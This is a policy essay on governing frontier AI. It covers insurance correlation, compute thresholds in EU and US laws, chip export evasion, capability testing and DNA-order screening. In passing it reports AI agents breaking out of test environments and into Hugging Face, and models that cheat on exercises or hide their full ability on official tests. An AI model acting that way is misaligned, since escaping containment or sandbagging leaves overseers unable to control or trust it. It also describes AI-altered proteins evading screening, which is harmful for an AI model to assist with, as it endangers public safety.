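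Insurers have good reason to be cautious because many customers rely on the same few models. If 10,000 insured companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI agent, and the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million, a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all 10,000 instead use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a faulty update breaks every agent at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year it happens. The insurer must therefore hold far more capital or refuse the business.

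In Vaid's networks, one agent's bad solution can spread to others that share its work, which suggests another way for losses to occur together. An insurer that set each agent's premium based only on that agent's behaviour would have charged far too little.

Above some level of harm, lawsuits and insurance give companies too little reason to take care, because no company or insurer could pay the damages. Nuclear power is an older example. The United States requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but it caps their total liability for an accident. It also licenses and inspects every reactor.

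## Compute thresholds, chip controls and other rules on AI inputs and capabilities

Inspectors can't tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one by looking at it, because both are large files of numbers. Governments therefore need another way to decide which models to inspect. Most lawmakers have chosen compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The United States has also restricted exports of the chips that do the calculating. Both measures regulate computing power much as drug laws regulate precursor chemicals, so they can fail in the same way if people find a substitute.

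### Why computing power looked like a good chokepoint

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them, but compute comes from chips, which somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Anderljung and Hazell were among the paper's 19 authors, and it adds detail to the stage of their Misuse Chain at which someone acquires a capability.

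The paper gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell them. Compute is quantifiable, so a law can set a threshold and a company can report whether it has passed it. Supply is also concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI.

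Sastry and colleagues discussed several ways to govern AI through compute. Governments could keep an international register of chips or require cloud companies to report very large training runs. Chip makers could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them. The researchers disagreed about which of these measures were desirable. They recommended not regulating small amounts of compute, and using such controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.

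They also warned that compute controls could fail. Better algorithms and chips would let more people reach a given level of AI capability. Some dangerous models need very little compute. MegaSyn, for example, ran on an old MacBook. Controls would also give people a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a rival supply chain. Better algorithms have turned out to be the worst problem for laws that rely on a fixed compute threshold.

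### Four thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply to a model. Computation is counted in operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. American lawmakers have mostly preferred a threshold ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
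|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Companies with revenue above $500 million also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
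| Obernolte–Trahan draft | 10²⁶, and revenue above $50 million | Similar to California's, plus audits by licensed outside organisations | Published for discussion in June, then reworked as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Reports on models and incidents, with frameworks, audits and outside assessments for bigger companies | Introduced in July, not passed |

Crossing the European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses unusual risk. A company can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. California's law is less flexible but demands less. A company can release any model, however dangerous, as long as the company publishes what the law requires and keeps to its own framework.

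In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

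In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- Any company that has trained a model above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and publish a report on each such model when it releases it.
- A company that over three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
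- A company that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire a licensed verifier, with access to its unredacted records, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

Precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that resembles Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model could do so by helping someone develop a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The bill therefore covers malicious users and also failures that involve no malicious user, which a misuse rule can't cover.

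Most of these duties concern disclosure and procedure, but the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Suspensions could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days at a time after a full one. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

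Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's verifier must refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only the very largest companies have to hire one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the fair objection that the decision to release a dangerous model would otherwise stay with its developer, which has a strong incentive to release it. The group also objects that the act's limits on state law would be permanent, unlike those in the June draft.

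### Congress in late November

Congress had passed none of this by the end of November. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month. At the end of September, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump instead.

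The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader for "a day-one plan for responsible regulation", including outside evaluation of models (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and stronger export controls (Giella, 2026), and neither senator proposed relying on punishing misuse.

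### How a threshold wears out

Suppose that in some year a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model with a dangerous ability, and that lawmakers choose their threshold for this reason. If C₀ is the compute needed in the first year, and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a developer needs only

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that g is about six. The last two columns below convert this into chips and money, assuming a run of about 96 days, chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

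| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 830 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | $640,000 |

A model with the same ability stops meeting the American definitions almost at once, and the European one after about 15 months. Its training also becomes harder to detect, because a data centre with 30,000 chips is a large industrial site, while the 140 chips needed after three years fit into a single room. Better chips would lower the cost further. The estimate that algorithms improve sixfold each year is uncertain, but a lower rate would only delay the problem. If they improved threefold each year, a developer would still need only about 1,100 chips after three years.

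Anthropic's experience suggests this is already happening. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's definition therefore seems to have missed some of the world's most capable models in the law's first year. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but laws are meant to bind companies that wouldn't publish them voluntarily.

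Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. That weakens one of the four reasons for choosing compute, because outsiders may badly misjudge a figure that the company itself can easily measure. A regulator would therefore need access to the company's records.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had described the weakness a year and a half earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their main example was o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. Its ability depends partly on how much compute it uses while answering, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

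Training compute has become hard to define. Regulators have to decide whether to count the compute one model uses to generate training data for another, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data. But each such decision gives companies a new way to stay just under the limit and gives regulators another thing to audit.

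Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the thresholds to become too broad as well, because the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any limit set in 2025, and ordinary models would later exceed it too. Anthropic's figures so far suggest the opposite. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models may need to raise the threshold as companies build bigger data centres, whereas covering every model with a given dangerous ability requires lowering it, by a factor of six a year on Ho and colleagues' estimate.

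The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill also directs that official to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower it. Deleting the restriction would be a simple improvement, but it would not help for long, because a threshold that followed the table down to 4.6 × 10²³ would cover a great many ordinary models. University laboratories would then have to complete paperwork meant for companies such as OpenAI.

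A compute threshold is still useful because, unlike a test of the model, it can apply before the model exists. Before training starts, a company already knows roughly how much compute it will use.

### Getting around chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules limited both a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, whose connections were just slow enough to fall outside the rules, and sold them legally in China. Illegal drug makers similarly evade chemical controls by using designer precursors, although Nvidia made its chips openly. The US government restricted the two chips a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later trained one of its best-known models on about 2,000 H800s.

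Some buyers smuggle the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of the size in the table's first row, if one company could gather them in one place. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them relabelled with the name of a fake company.

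Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged on 1 December 2026 that some of its chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter briefs House lawmakers on export control compliance* (2026). The next day lawmakers questioned the company's top lawyer behind closed doors for nine and a half hours. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said afterwards that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of complying with the export rules. According to Meeks, Huang had named the lawyer as the person responsible, but the lawyer said it wasn't really him. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, said the company had probably kept the controls of a video game chip maker (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026)). Because the interview was private, this is only the lawmakers' account.

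If they are right, the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain has had surprisingly little supervision. Having few suppliers helps only if the suppliers check their customers or the government checks the suppliers. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has now demanded evidence from Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect.

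A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing any, by renting time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. American export rules have mostly applied to shipping a chip, not to using one remotely. Remote use is in one way easier to deal with than smuggling, which puts chips out of reach, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, just as the provider of a hosted model can. Regulators would learn which customers to ask about from the cloud company reports that Sastry and colleagues proposed.

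Training on a rival's outputs avoids even more of the cost. The rival has already paid for the compute that produced a good answer, and the copier needs only enough compute to learn from it. Anthropic's complaint about Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories concerned fraudulent accounts, which no limit on chip exports would have closed.

Despite these gaps, chip controls probably have a more lasting effect than most drug precursor laws did, because nobody has found a quick substitute for ASML's machines. Moonshot was short of computing capacity within days of launching Kimi K3. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that make algorithms more efficient. A shortage of chips slows those experiments too, while a training threshold counts only the compute that goes into a finished model.

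Moonshot's shortage may have given the company a reason to publish K3's weights. If export controls contributed to the shortage, they made it harder for a Chinese company to build models, but they may also have had the unwelcome side effect of encouraging it to publish their weights.

### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company rather than each model. A law would apply to any business that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, whatever its models look like. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too fast for rules on each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that only five to ten American firms were working at the frontier, which is few enough for a regulator to know well.

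Company-level duties can also cover what happens before a release, such as how a developer guards its algorithms or watches for staff who might sabotage a safety system. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, so a rule that took effect only when a model went on sale would have come too late. In the sponsors' statement on the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited a breakout from a developer's test environment that week as an argument for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

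The FRONTIER Act adopts this idea only in part. Its duties apply only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so a developer that spent $20 billion but kept every model just below that figure would have no duties. The higher tiers also require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that raised $3 billion, spent it on a very capable model and sold nothing would have to report critical incidents, but it would need no safety framework or audit. Removing the compute test for the largest spenders and letting spending alone decide the tier would close both gaps.

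Even then, a spending threshold tracks a fixed danger no better than a compute threshold does. In the table, the cost of the same ability falls from $139 million to $640,000 in three years, and nobody would set a threshold low enough to include every company with $640,000. Rules on companies therefore mostly cover whichever company reaches an ability first. They are still valuable, because new dangerous abilities will usually appear first at a company with a great deal of money, and everyone else could learn from its reports what to prepare for. This fits well with Toner's adaptation buffer. But the rules would not cover a criminal who rents a cluster three years later, or a foreign laboratory that does no business in the United States.

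### Testing what a model can do

A more direct approach is to test a model for the dangerous ability and base the developer's duties on the result. A test works regardless of how much the model cost or whether its developer copied someone else's. Useful tests of hacking exist, such as AISI's simulated networks, and running one can cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

But a legal test has to be more reliable than a research test, because a company's right to sell its product may depend on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. A legislature can still pass such a law, but somebody has to pay to develop the methods first, or companies will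 choose their own tests.

Tests can miss attacks that a model completes only rarely. If a model succeeds once in every 50 attempts on average, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98% chance of at least one. Testers also have to guess how skilfully other people will use the model, and a model that cheats on ordinary exercises may not show its full ability on an official test.

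Tests and thresholds work better together than alone. Regulators could use a low compute threshold as an inexpensive way to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which of those models need expensive precautions. The European rules come closest to this, since they start with a compute threshold and let the Commission consider a model's capabilities. This arrangement still misses specialised models such as MegaSyn, which would fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary software.

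### A ban on "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and any system with any listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

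Like precursor chemicals, the "precursor" traits on the bill's list may be harmless by themselves. The bill bans them because of what somebody could build next. The list is the purest capability rule of the proposals described here, because an ability is the same however little compute went into it, so the list does not become outdated as algorithms improve.

Its weakness is that a dangerous trait can be hard to separate from useful ones, as Moonshot found when it tried to filter the hacking out of K3.1 Pro. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If a listed trait is common in today's models, nearly everyone the ban affects will be an ordinary customer, as with a ban on fertiliser.

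In November Casar named a narrower target, recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Hickenlooper's letter also suggested considering a ban on this. A ban would affect far fewer people, since only AI developers do this work. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan noted, those developers are already trying to automate much of their research, and there is no obvious point at which a programming assistant becomes a system that improves itself. The law would have to specify how much of the work a person must do, and inspectors would need access inside the company to check.

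### DNA orders and the skills of 153 novices

Someone who wants to make a virus with an AI model's help still needs physical materials, including DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer can email a sequence and receive the DNA by post. Many compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A group of leading suppliers agreed on common screening standards in 2009.

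Governments have mostly left screening of synthetic DNA orders voluntary. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not require screening by suppliers whose customers don't use federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

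Voluntary screening has obvious gaps. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A customer can also split a suspicious order among several sellers, much as money launderers split large deposits into small ones (smurfing), so suppliers would have to share records to detect it.

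AI can also help a customer disguise an order. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), writing in Science, used AI protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, changing each protein's sequence while keeping the structure that makes it work. Screening software missed many of them, but after its makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Unlisted chemicals pose the same problem, but software makers can update a screening program much faster than diplomats can amend a treaty's lists.

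Screening is more useful if the laboratory work is hard, because an unskilled attacker will need several orders and several attempts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested how far AI removes that difficulty. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Over several weeks, participants attempted tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

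Only 5.2% of participants with AI finished the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (about four people and five, respectively), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn beginners into virologists in 2025, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. So few participants finished that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the completion rate less than a third of the time. The participants were also novices, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, and the models tested are now more than a year out of date. A newer model may be better at explaining why a cell culture died, but it still can't supply the DNA.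 A DNA supplier that screens orders can refuse a customer without knowing which model gave the advice.
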